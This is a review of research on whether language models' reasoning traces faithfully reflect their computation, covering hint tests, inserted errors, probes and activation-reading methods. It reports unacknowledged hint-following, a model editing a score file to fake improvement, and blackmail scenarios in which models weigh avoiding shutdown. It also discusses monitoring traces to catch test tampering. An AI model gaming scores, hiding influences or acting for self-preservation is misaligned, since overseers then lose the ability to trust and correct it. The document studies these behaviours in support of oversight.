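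Part of this gap probably comes from the word lists, which include "consistent" for the earlier-answer hint, "source" for the metadata hint and "evaluation" for the grader hint. A trace that calls a result consistent with the laws of thermodynamics would count as acknowledging an earlier answer. Traces often run to thousands of tokens, so they are much more likely than short answers to contain such accidental matches.

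The acknowledgement is usually absent from the models' answers, but the data don't establish Young's stronger claim that models "systematically suppress" it. The models were instructed to select exactly one answer, and a reply with a letter and a line of explanation doesn't need to mention the professor. One could test for suppression by asking the models to list everything that influenced their choice and checking whether they still left out the hint.

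The result for a developer is much the same whatever the cause. If the only explanation a developer sees is the closing message, and that message doesn't mention a comment, the omission is weak evidence that the model ignored the comment. A summary of the reasoning might reveal more, if the summariser keeps the model's mention of the comment.

### What silence about a hint establishes

When the answer switches and the trace doesn't mention the hint, the trace leaves out something that probably mattered. The rest of the trace may still describe steps that led to the answer. In the shipping question, the model might have settled on A because of the professor's opinion and then written a justification. Or the opinion might have changed how the model read the offer, so that the argument about passing the 50-euro mark did lead to A. The trace is the same in both cases, so the hint test can't show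 which one happened.

Zaman and Srivastava use this distinction to argue that a trace that omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, because it has to compress a computation that happens in many parts of the model at once. They first repeated the hint test on three small models and found that the traces for at least 80 per cent of the switched answers omitted the hint. They then looked for signs that those traces still influenced the answers.

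In one experiment, they gave a model the question without the hint, together with the trace it had written with the hint. The difference this makes is the indirect effect:

indirect effect = p(hinted answer | no hint, trace written with hint) − p(hinted answer | no hint, trace written without hint)

where p is the model's probability for the hinted answer, and the researchers average the difference over many questions. Suppose the probability of A in the shipping question is 0.10 with the original trace and 0.35 with the trace about exceeding 50 euros. The second trace has then added 0.25, although the professor appears nowhere in the prompt. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was reliably above zero for all three models on all three sets of questions. So these traces carried part of the hint's influence, and were more than justifications added after the fact. The result does not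 hold everywhere. For the larger Qwen-3-32B with the metadata hint, the effect was negative, which means that its traces made the hinted answer less likely.

Their other argument is less convincing. They sampled 128 responses to each question and calculated how likely it was that at least one of k responses that switched to the hinted answer would disclose the hint. For the model gemma-3-4b with the professor hint, this reached nearly 0.9 with 16 responses. Zaman and Srivastava see the rise as a sign that many omissions are a matter of limited space. But the chance of at least one disclosure rises with the number of attempts whatever the reason for the omissions. If each response independently has probability d of disclosing the hint, the chance is

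1 − (1 − d)^k

With d = 0.13 and k = 16, this is 0.89, so a model that discloses the hint only about one time in eight would produce the same result. The experiment also gave the models more attempts without giving them more room in each one. Naming a professor takes a few words, and the typical trace in Young's study had between 827 and 3,818 tokens, depending on the model. Extra attempts hardly helped the three small models disclose the metadata hint or the visual one. The experiment does show that gemma can disclose the professor hint, but a developer normally sees one response, not whichever of 16 discloses the most.

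Barez and colleagues reply only briefly to Zaman and Srivastava. They acknowledge the warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but answer that any notable degree of it is still dangerous. Much of the disagreement comes from how the two papers define faithfulness. Barez and colleagues require an explanation to identify all causally important factors. It need not include every computation, but a hint that reverses the answer is clearly important. Zaman and Srivastava ask whether the text the model does write matches its computation. Both papers treat the disclosure rate as a partial measure, and Barez and colleagues add that a high rate would not guarantee that a model discloses its other influences or that its remaining steps matter.

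Which definition is more useful depends on what the developer wants to do. A reviewer checking the answer can find the mistake by comparing the sentence about exceeding 50 euros with the shop's offer, whether or not the trace mentions the professor. A team trying to prevent the next mistake needs to know that the professor's opinion caused this one, and the trace doesn't show that.

### Whether an incomplete trace is still useful for monitoring

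METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, disputes another conclusion that people draw from hint tests. Its *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) examines whether traces contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice, which is a lower bar than containing everything relevant to a decision. METR proposes treating the trace as a scratchpad that a model uses when a task requires planning or remembering intermediate results, rather than as a narrative about its reasoning.

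If this view is right, a model can follow a simple hint without writing anything down, but if a clue takes work to use, that work should show up in the trace. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a test in which models were given questions that were infeasible without a clue. When a model needed its written reasoning to use the clue, the trace almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to detect that the model had used it.

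In the shipping question, the researchers might replace the professor's opinion with a short program that prints the letter A only after several calculations. A model that relies on the program would probably write out the calculations, and a monitor could spot them even if the model never said its answer came from the program.

Barez and colleagues largely accept this use of traces and recommend continuing to monitor them. They agree that an incomplete trace can help a monitor if it contains some sign of the behaviour. But they worry that a trace may contribute to a model's answer on one task and not on another, so they want researchers to test faithfulness task by task.

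METR's result is most reassuring about complicated misbehaviour, such as a plan to tamper with a test suite. It is not very reassuring about the colleague's comment, "Should be >=", which is about as simple as a hint can be. A model could follow it without writing anything about it.

### Newer models and coding tasks

The test needs hints that change the model's answers. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work on* quotes Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4, which found that the model used clues in the prompt much less often than its predecessors, making existing tests less informative. If only 2 per cent of 498 answers switch, the disclosure rate is based on ten cases, and five disclosures out of ten would be compatible with a true rate from about 20 to 80 per cent.

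*Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* gets more data by also examining answers that don't switch. In 67 to 76 per cent of its cases, models kept their correct answer despite a misleading cue, and many of those traces didn't mention the cue either. These omissions are harder to interpret because the cue may have had no effect, in which case the model had nothing to disclose.

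The main experiments by Chen, Young, and Zaman and Srivastava all used short questions with fixed answer options. One of Chen's hints was a snippet of Python, but the questions were still multiple choice. In *Lie to Me*, Young lists code generation among the tasks on which disclosure may differ. OpenAI's cheating experiment involved programming, but it recorded what a model wrote when it cheated on its own, without a planted hint.

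Rates for misleading hints may not apply to the colleague's comment, which was correct. Cornish and Rogers (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles. According to Young, the model acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. Helpful hints are everywhere in a programming project, in comments, documentation and existing code. If the result carries over, an agent's trace will seldom mention them. This will usually be harmless, but the agent might also follow an outdated comment without mentioning it.

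To run this kind of test on the shipping repair, researchers would need a hint that changes the code without breaking it. They could plant a comment recommending `not total < 50`, which gives the same result as `total >= 50` but is an unusual way to write the check. An agent would hardly ever write that line without the comment, so few switches would happen by chance and the correction for them would be small. Both versions pass all twelve tests, so running them would give the agent no reason to drop the recommendation. The researchers could then count how many of the runs that end with the unusual line mention the comment in the trace, and how many mention it in the closing message.

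## Cutting, corrupting and probing the written steps

A reasoning trace can leave out the colleague's comment and still contain steps that the answer depends on, or it can list correct steps that made no difference. To test whether the answer depends on the written steps, researchers cut traces short, insert errors or replace the traces, and check whether the answer changes. They also use probes to look for the answer in the model's activations before the trace ends. In these experiments, the written steps tended to matter most on tasks that were hard for the model. On easy questions, the answer was often available before the model had written any reasoning.

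### One trace altered in four ways

Suppose a customer of the online shop orders three mugs at 12 euros each and a teapot at 18 euros, and has a voucher for 10 per cent off. Shipping costs 4.90 euros unless the discounted order comes to at least 50 euros. A model works out what the customer pays:

1. Three mugs at 12 euros cost 36 euros.
2. With the teapot, the order comes to 54 euros.
3. The voucher takes off 5.40 euros.
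4. That leaves 48.60 euros.
5. This is less than 50 euros, so shipping adds 4.90 euros, which makes 53.50 euros.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, proposed four ways of altering a model's written reasoning. In the truncation test, they cut the reasoning off early, for example after step 2, and asked for the answer immediately. In the error test, they put a mistake into one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. In the paraphrasing test, a second model reworded the opening steps without seeing the question, and the first model continued from there. In the filler test, they replaced all the steps with dots.

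| Change | If the answer is still 53.50 euros | If the answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Cut after step 2 | The model could do without the later steps | The later steps probably contributed |
| Step 1 now gives 39 euros | The model ignored or corrected the error | An answer of 51.30 euros suggests that the model used the wrong figure |
| Steps 1 to 3 reworded | The exact wording probably carried no hidden information | The wording mattered, or the paraphrase lost something |
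| Dots instead of steps | The model could do without the content of the steps | The model probably needed the content |

The figure of 51.30 euros follows from the error. If the mugs cost 39 euros, the order comes to 57 euros, the voucher reduces it to 51.30 and shipping is free. Any other new answer might only mean that the change confused the model.

An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the steps are unfaithful, because the model may have done the same five calculations internally as well as in writing. In one test, Zaman and Srivastava nevertheless replaced the whole trace with three dots and counted it as unfaithful if the answer stayed the same. That test measures whether the model needed the text, not whether the text describes the computation. A changed answer doesn't prove faithfulness either, because the trace may still omit an influence such as the colleague's comment.

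Lanham and colleagues also compared the dots with no text at all, to test whether a long trace helps just by giving the model more computation before it answers. If the dots had raised accuracy, the model could have been doing useful work that it never wrote down.

### Results from 2023

Their main model had 175 billion parameters and answered eight sets of multiple-choice questions, with traces that averaged four sentences. The trace changed the answer less than 10 per cent of the time on three sets of science questions, but more than 60 per cent of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems. Dots did not improve accuracy, and paraphrased traces worked about as well as the originals.

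The gain in accuracy from writing out the steps poorly predicted how much the model depended on them. On a set of logic questions, the steps raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet the model's answers depended on them more than in any other set except AQuA.

On seven of the eight sets, a smaller, 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the large one did. On addition problems, models relied less on the written steps when the sums were easier or the models were larger. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a model relies less on its written steps when it can predict the answer without them.

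These experiments established the method, but their rates come from very short traces from one 2023 model family. The result for dots may not generalize either. Wang's (2026) position paper, *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, cites later work in which meaningless filler preserved much of the benefit of reasoning on some tasks.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, repeated two of the tests on five small models and four kinds of two-option question. Replacing the reasoning with dots changed at most 20 per cent of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question type. They also replaced the reasoning with steps that led to the wrong answer. On questions about anachronisms, this changed more than half of each model's answers, although four of the five models had gained little or nothing from reasoning on those questions.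 So a model may follow wrong steps even when it doesn't need steps to answer. If an inserted error changes the answer to the shop question, the written steps can evidently override the model's own calculation, but the original answer may not have depended on them.

### Inserted errors on easy and hard tasks

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, studied when a model's written steps constrain its answer. They used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three sets of tasks: school maths problems, MMLU exam questions, and BIG-Bench Hard, a varied collection of difficult reasoning tasks. They kept only questions that the model had answered correctly in several steps.

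In the maths problems, the researchers changed a number or an operation, such as plus to minus. In the other tasks, they inserted a false statement, such as a confident claim that a wrong option was correct, or reversed a conclusion. They placed the error a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through the trace, deleted everything after it, and made the model continue from the altered step.

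The table shows how often the final answer was then wrong, with the model's normal accuracy on each set in brackets.

| Model | School maths | Exam questions | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

Each model carried errors through to its answer more often on the question sets where it was less accurate. The DeepSeek model fits this pattern, although Jia and Mu treat it as an exception because it followed fewer errors on the exam questions than in school maths. It was also more accurate on the exam questions.

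The table doesn't separate the effect of the task from that of the kind of error, because only the maths problems contained altered numbers. Jia and Mu therefore altered numbers in a harder arithmetic task too, and Gemma answered wrongly in 64.5 per cent of cases. False statements in the easy maths problems led to wrong answers in only 6.5 per cent of cases. Across 29 exam subjects with the same format and the same kinds of error, the share of wrong answers ranged from 7.5 per cent in high-school psychology to 53.7 per cent in global facts. The researchers consider this comparison across subjects their cleanest evidence.

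The kind of error still matters in some cases. In the hard arithmetic task, false statements misled Gemma only 18.6 per cent of the time, far less often than altered numbers did. The size of a numerical error made little difference. Adding 1 to a number had almost the same effect as more than doubling it.

Automatic grading overstated some of the rates. In a random sample of the BIG-Bench Hard results, the software counted 44 per cent of answers as following the error, but two human annotators found only 24 per cent. That is still more than the 15 per cent they found for exam questions and the zero for school maths.

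When the answer stayed correct, the model had either carried on as if the error weren't there or corrected it openly, as in "wait, three mugs cost 36 euros". The results don't show how often each happened, because the share of cases put in the first group ranged from 4 to 89 per cent depending on the instructions given to the language model that sorted them.

The DeepSeek model followed the fewest errors. It is the only one of the three trained specifically to reason, as the models in current coding agents usually are, though it is tiny by comparison. But the researchers altered the steps after its thinking section. If that section was still in the prompt, it may already have contained the right answer.

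If the pattern holds for programming, an error in the trace of an easy repair will often not carry over into the code. An agent might write that the shop's rule excludes orders of exactly 50 euros and still produce the correct `>=`. On a hard task, a wrong step is more likely to end up in the code, so reading the trace during the run is more useful, though the developer would have to step in before the agent built on the mistake.

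### Whether the altered traces are too artificial

A capable model would hardly ever write that three mugs at 12 euros each cost 39 euros, so we may learn little about its ordinary reasoning from how it reacts to that sentence. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) report evidence for this concern in *Thought Branches*. They gave a model invented scenarios in which it could blackmail someone or report wrongdoing, and inserted sentences into its reasoning that might discourage it from doing so, such as expressions of doubt. They wrote some of these sentences by hand or took them from other traces. For more natural ones, they had the model generate the next sentence many times from the same point and picked those with the intended meaning.

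The handwritten and borrowed sentences changed the decision little. The model's own sentences had much larger effects, and some kinds eliminated blackmail entirely.

This mainly weakens results in which nothing changed. A model that ignores the 39 euros might still have followed a mistake of its own. But when the answer changes to exactly 51.30 euros, the model must have continued calculating with the wrong figure, so the oddness of the sentence is a poor explanation. Similarly, Jia and Mu found that continuations that ended in a wrong answer repeated more of the inserted text than those that ignored it.

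Jia and Mu also argue that agents often receive errors they did not write, for example in a tool's output or a subagent's report. The artificial test is fairly realistic for a coding agent that reads an outdated comment, but it is less informative about mistakes that arise within the model's own reasoning.

Deleting a step can also appear to have no effect because the model writes it again later. If researchers removed the sum of 54 euros, the model might recalculate it two sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore generated new continuations until the deleted content no longer came back. In the blackmail scenario, sentences in which the model cited its own survival disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them hardly affected the decision. Sentences that laid out a plan had more influence, though a reader looking for the motive would probably have picked the ones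 about survival.

### Finding the answer before the trace ends

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined two large open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. At successive points in each trace, they tried to determine the model's final answer in three ways. A probe used the activations so far to predict which of four options the model would choose. In forced answering, a form of truncation, they made the model answer immediately. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and reported which answer, if any, the reasoning had reached.

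On a corrected version of MMLU, where most questions mainly require recall, the probe and forced answering were highly accurate from the beginning of the trace, while Gemini could identify the answer only later. The probe's confidence was at least 90 per cent throughout 215 of 522 DeepSeek traces (41 per cent).

On GPQA-Diamond, a harder subset of the GPQA science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between how fast the probe and Gemini improved over the trace, with zero meaning the same pace. For DeepSeek, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For gpt-oss, it was 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond, so even on the harder questions the probe improved faster than Gemini did from reading the model's text.

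Gemini's instructions allowed it to give no answer when the text was inconclusive, which may explain part of the gap. A person reading the same text might have guessed the answer earlier.

The probe's early readings were accurate enough to let the model stop reasoning sooner with little loss of accuracy. When the researchers stopped DeepSeek's MMLU traces once the probe reached 95 per cent confidence, they kept 97 per cent of the original accuracy and saved 68 per cent of the tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, a threshold of 80 per cent also kept 97 per cent of the accuracy and saved half the tokens.

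Choosing a tool call is closer to what a coding agent does than answering a multiple-choice question. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, predicted tool-calling decisions from the model's activations, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. By contrast, in *Why2Speak* (2026), a paper on models that can abstain from acting, a probe three-quarters of the way through the reasoning predicted the decision no better than the input text alone did, but its AUROC reached 0.976 at the end. Neither result shows when a coding agent settles on an edit such as `>=`.

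### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

A probe may find information that the model never uses. Forced answering partly avoids this problem because the model itself produces the answer. But the model may have computed that answer only when interrupted, so the test doesn't show that the model had already reached it.

Cox and colleagues used probes to predict a model's final answer from its activations at the last token before the reasoning began. The AUROC was above 0.9 on most tasks, but between 0.69 and 0.88 on logic questions, where writing out the steps helped most. They then tried steering, which meant pushing the activations in the direction that the probe associated with the opposite answer. This flipped answers more often than equally strong pushes in unrelated directions.

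The unrelated pushes also flipped some answers, and close to half when they were very strong, as expected if the model was guessing. In a reasoning model, both kinds of push had little effect. Esakkiraja and colleagues used steering to change between 7 and 79 per cent of tool-calling decisions, depending on the model and benchmark. Jia and Mu could predict from activations whether a model would follow an inserted error, but steering along a single direction didn't change whether it did. Reading something from activations therefore does not guarantee that changing it will change the behaviour. For this reason, Wang treats probe results alone as evidence only of timing, unless an intervention supports them.

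A probe might also be detecting the next word rather than the final answer. Just before a model writes "48.60", its activations must contain what it needs to write that number, even if its final answer will be 53.50. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained separate probes for the option about to appear and for the final answer. On artificial puzzles, when the model was about to name a wrong option, the probes for the upcoming option were right 96.6 per cent of the time. The probes for the final answer were right 22.1 per cent of the time, close to the 18.6 per cent expected by chance.

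Han and colleagues also tested MMLU, using another model and a probe that covered the whole trace so far. The final answer was much easier to decode than the next option, which makes it less likely that Boppana and colleagues' probe picked up only upcoming words on MMLU. But Han and colleagues changed the model, task and probe together, so they can't explain why the results differ. A probe on a new task would need the same check.

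### Text written after the answer is settled

Even if the model has settled on 53.50 euros before step 1, the statement that three mugs at 12 euros cost 36 euros is still true of the order. But it would be a mistake to infer that the model found its answer by doing this sum.

Statements about the model's own progress are more likely to mislead. For example, Boppana and colleagues asked the model what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe predicted an answer with over 90 per cent confidence before the first step, but the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The researchers attribute such text to training that mainly rewards correct answers. Such training favours relevant, well-supported statements, but not brevity or announcing the answer early.

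Later steps can also change an answer that seemed settled. Another question asked for the output of a line of code in Python 3. The probe reached 90 per cent confidence in the answer that is correct in Python 2. The difference between the versions came up in the trace at step 38, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed. Stopping the trace when the probe reached 90 per cent would have kept the wrong answer.

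In DeepSeek's MMLU traces, reconsiderations and corrections were about twice as common per step when the probe's confidence was not consistently high. Such sentences therefore often accompany real uncertainty, but the researchers found no reliable link between when these sentences appeared and when the probe's prediction shifted.

When a model has settled on a wrong answer, the trace supporting it must contain a false statement or a gap in the argument, because valid steps from true premises can't lead to a false conclusion. Cox and colleagues found both flaws when they steered models towards wrong answers. One model supported its answer to a sports question by claiming that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Other traces stated correct facts and then drew a conclusion that didn't follow. A developer can check for these flaws without knowing when the model settled on its answer.

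### Looking for the decisive step

A developer who skims a long trace may be looking for the moment when the agent found the bug. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether the text reveals such moments. They had small Qwen3 models solve maths problems, then went back to each step of a solution and let the model continue from there 50 times. The importance of a step is

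A = V_after − V_before

where V_before is the share of continuations from just before the step that reach the model's original answer, and V_after is the share from just after it. If 20 of 50 continuations reached 53.50 euros before step 3 and 45 did so after it, the importance of step 3 would be 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. The researchers called a step consequential if they were at least 95 per cent sure that it had changed the share by more than 0.1.

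Only 1.8 per cent of the steps in their main test were consequential, and these did not necessarily stand out. In one geometry problem, the model wrote at step 220 that it might have misread the setup and should check again, but this changed nothing. At step 305, it wrote that the coordinates of one point might be wrong, and the share rose from about 52 to 94 per cent.

In this study, four Qwen language models read the solutions and rated each step. The best model's score was one-ninth of the noise ceiling, an estimate of the highest score possible given random variation in the measurements.

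Training the judges on measured importance helped, mostly for solutions that ended in a wrong answer. Of the 0.5 per cent of steps that the trained judges rated highest, 55 to 60 per cent were consequential in wrong solutions, compared with 8 to 16 per cent in correct ones. Du and colleagues suspect that wrong solutions are easier to judge partly because the decisive step is often the one that states the answer.

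If these rates applied to a coding agent's trace of 200 steps, about four steps would be consequential. A sentence that sounds like a breakthrough would then be weak evidence of what made the patch work. Developers might recognise the important steps better than these models did, particularly in code they know, but the study did not test that.

A step can also be necessary without being important by this measure. If the model would calculate 36 euros for the mugs in every continuation, step 1 has an importance of zero, but the correct total depends on that sum, so a developer checking the result still needs to verify it.

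Some traces contain no decisive step. On 100 questions of moral judgement, 58 per cent of one model's traces contained a decisive step, but only 15 per cent did when the prompt included a cue suggesting an answer. The colleague's comment could have the same effect in the shipping repair by determining the edit before the trace begins.

A team using an open-weight model could check this by restarting the agent from several points in its trace and comparing the edits. This check isn't possible with Claude because its original reasoning is encrypted.

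## Comparing a model's explanation with its internal activity

Anthropic's researchers, unlike outside developers, can read Claude's activations. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added two numbers, then asked the model how it had done so. It described a different method. Researchers have since read single words from a model's activations, which is much quicker than tracing a computation and might eventually suit a display for programmers.

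### How Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59

A model processes each token in a series of layers. Attention moves information between tokens, and artificial neurons process the information at each token. Most neurons take part in many unrelated calculations, so a list of active neurons explains little. Lindsey and colleagues therefore built a replacement model that uses 30 million components called features instead of neurons. Each feature responds to a narrower pattern than a neuron does, often one that a person can recognise, and only a few hundred features are active at any one token.

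To find out what a feature did in arithmetic, the researchers measured its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. One feature was active when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. For the prompt `calc: 36+59=`, they calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer, dropped the weak contributions and grouped similar features by hand. They call the result an attribution graph.

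In this graph, one path worked out the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and numbers ending in 9 activated a feature for that pair of endings, which activated features for sums ending in 5. A parallel path estimated the size of the sum, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 leading to a feature for a sum near 92. Together the two paths pointed to 95. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper on the method, also identifies a path of intermediate precision.

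The researchers then asked Claude for the sum in one word. After it answered 95, they asked how it had got there. Claude replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph for this longer prompt contained the same groups of features as before. Claude's description is correct arithmetic and resembles the last-digit path, which also combines the 6 and the 9. But the graph shows a rough estimate of the total instead of a carried 1.

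Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learns each ability. It learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learns to add through parameter adjustments that make correct answers more likely, so its explanation need not match its method. Similarly, when a developer asks an agent how it found a bug, the agent's answer could differ from what it actually did. Claude wrote its explanation after answering, just as the Replit agent described its "panic" after the event, so the example doesn't show that steps written before an answer differ as much from the method used to reach it.

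### How the researchers checked the graph

The graph describes the replacement model, which may work differently from Claude. To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed one group of features at a time in Claude itself by reversing their activity. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Claude confidently answered 98. The answer was still about the right size, but its last digit was now that of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for 9 should have given 92, with the last digit of 6 + 6, but Claude answered 91. Suppressing the features for rough size disrupted the size estimate but not the last-digit path.

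Claude also used the feature for 6 and 9 outside arithmetic problems. In a list of academic references, the feature helped Claude predict the year in which a journal published its 36th volume. Replacing it with the feature for 9 and 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998.

These results are good evidence for separate paths, though not for a complete account of the calculation. The method makes several approximations:

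| Approximation | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Features replace neurons | They reproduce the neurons' output with a normalised error of 21.7 per cent; the graph includes the difference but cannot explain it |
| Attention stays fixed | The graph shows what information moved between tokens, but not why |
| The graph shows only active features | It can miss a feature that mattered because something had switched it off |
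| Software removes weak connections | The graph typically has a tenth as many nodes and explains about 20 per cent less of the behaviour |
| People name and group the features | A label may be broader than what the feature responds to |

Holding attention fixed is a particular problem for multiple-choice questions, which most of the hint experiments used. When the researchers asked in which year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that Claude picked option B because a feature marked it as correct, but not how Claude had recognised 1945 as the right year. A graph of a hinted answer could likewise leave out the step where the hint took effect.

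Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from those successes. Ameisen and colleagues add that even a simplified graph takes considerable time and effort to understand, so a developer could not use these graphs to follow an agent's work while the agent is running.

### Reading words from activations

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published a faster method, which Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) summarises. The method looks for verbalizable representations, which are patterns in a model's activations that correspond to something the model could put into words. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) describes verbalizable information as information a model does not output but could if asked.

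The method is called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table of numbers that records how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. Here the inputs are the activations at one layer and token, and the outputs are the activations in the final layer, at the same token or a later one. The researchers average this table over many positions and ordinary texts:

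J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t

where h_ℓ,t stands for the activations at layer ℓ and token t, and h_final,t′ for those in the final layer at token t′. To read a particular activation, software multiplies it by this average and then applies the model's own last step, which gives every token in the vocabulary a probability:

readout = softmax(W_U × norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ,t))

Norm rescales the activations as the model normally does, the matrix W_U assigns scores to tokens, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The top-ranked tokens are those the activation tends to make more likely, either immediately or later in the text. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J_ℓ and treats a middle layer as if it were the last.

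Each token also has its own direction in the activations, called a J-lens vector. The J-space consists of all weighted sums of at most 25 of these vectors, with no negative weights. The part of an activation that doesn't fit such a sum lies outside the J-space.

Anthropic reports that when Claude read code with a bug nobody had mentioned, the word "ERROR" appeared in the readout. If it appeared while an agent was reading `if total > 50:`, a developer would have a hint that the model had detected a problem before writing anything. The developer could not tell from the word alone whether the problem was the comparison or something else on the line.

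### Swapping and removing the words

A word in the readout could be a by-product of a decision made elsewhere in the model. To test this, the researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and name it. Just before Claude answered, "Soccer" was at the top of the readout. When they replaced the pattern for "Soccer" with an equally strong one for "Rugby", Claude named rugby.

In another test, Claude had to complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider", which was in neither the prompt nor the answer, appeared in the readout partway through the layers, and replacing it with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Replacing "France" with "China" changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency, so several calculations evidently used the same pattern.

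In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, considers a simpler explanation for such results. The patterns for France and Paris might overlap, so that changing the country is just an imprecise way of changing the answer. If so, swapping Paris directly should work about as well. But in the relevant layers of Claude, swapping the intermediate word, such as France, worked much better than swapping the answer. Nanda's team replicated the core claims on the open-weight model Qwen 3.6 27B, though on some prompts the two swaps worked about equally well.

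Some tasks depend heavily on the J-space, though it accounts for less than a tenth of Claude's internal activity. When the researchers removed its most active contents throughout a text, Claude still wrote fluently, answered multiple-choice questions and found facts in passages about as well as before. But its performance on multi-step reasoning fell to almost zero, and its summaries and rhyming poems were worse than those of a much smaller model.

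One experiment shows this division in how Claude handled a single passage. After researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, Claude identified a Spanish passage as French and named Victor Hugo when asked for an author who wrote in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. Correcting a familiar comparison in code may be similarly automatic for a capable model. If so, the colleague's comment could lead the model to write `>=` without appearing in the readout, just as it could be absent from the reasoning trace.

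Another of Anthropic's examples is closer to what a reviewer might want to catch. During an audit before its release, Claude Opus 4.6 was asked to improve a system's performance score and instead edited the file that contained the score. The word "realistic" appeared in the readout when the model decided on the edit, and "manipulation" appeared as it typed the false values. Anthropic considers "realistic" a likely sign that the model wanted the data to look plausible.

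But the J-lens also picks up words the model may be about to write, and "realistic" could be one of them. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analyses the readout mathematically as a prediction of future output, made up of short-range predictions of a few concepts. Han and colleagues found the same difficulty with probes that detected the next option rather than the final answer. Anthropic's summary doesn't describe a swap or removal for the score file.

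In a simulated test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. "Fake" and "fictional" appeared early in the readout of its internal activity, and the model never blackmailed the executive. When the researchers suppressed such words, it sometimes did, which suggests that its good behaviour partly depended on recognising the test.

### Detecting unfaithful traces

*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses the J-lens to sort reasoning traces into faithful and unfaithful ones. Its detector, VERITAS, starts from pairs of traces for the same question, one faithful and one unfaithful. It divides each trace into five parts and, for each part and layer, calculates the difference in average activations between the two kinds. The J-lens then translates these differences into words. Words about context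 and checking tended to indicate faithful traces, while words about explaining and reporting tended to indicate unfaithful ones.

For a new trace, the detector measures which of these words are active, where in the layers and the text they are active, and how this changes from one part to the next. A simple classifier combines the measurements. All traces for a question were in either the training data or the test data, so the classifier could not succeed by recognising questions from the training data.

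The paper used two collections of reasoning traces. In BonaFide, every trace followed a misleading hint, and a trace counts as faithful if it acknowledges relying on the hint. In FaithCoT-Bench, experts labelled traces for faithfulness on algebra (AQuA), logic (LogiQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and biomedicine (HLE-Bio). The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the detector's accuracy on faithful and on unfaithful traces, so guessing scores 0.5. The activations come from the small model Qwen3-4B.

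| Traces | Number (share unfaithful) | Language-model judge | Best other baseline | VERITAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BonaFide | 1,016 (88%) | 0.581 | 0.819 | 0.852 |
| AQuA | 354 (23%) | 0.673 | 0.730 | 0.765 |
| LogiQA | 400 (32%) | 0.606 | 0.709 | 0.719 |
| TruthfulQA | 389 (28%) | 0.571 | 0.726 | 0.768 |
| HLE-Bio | 161 (40%) | 0.444 | 0.552 | 0.641 |

The other baselines were the improbability of the text, the truncation test, two measures of how the answer's probability changes over the trace, and two probes on raw activations. VERITAS beat the best of them by 1 to 9 points with Qwen and by 4 to 10 points with Llama-3.1-8B. Its scores with Llama-3.1-8B ranged from 0.621 to 0.884.

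VERITAS's advantage may be smaller in practice. Its scores are for the best-performing combination of measurements, while the probes used one fixed layer. On BonaFide with Qwen, one probe had a slightly higher AUROC than VERITAS (0.898 versus 0.883). The judges were models with only 7 or 8 billion parameters and reasoning switched off, so a stronger judge might have done better. The abstract gives the gain over the judges as 28.4 per cent, but the averages in the results table imply about 38 per cent.

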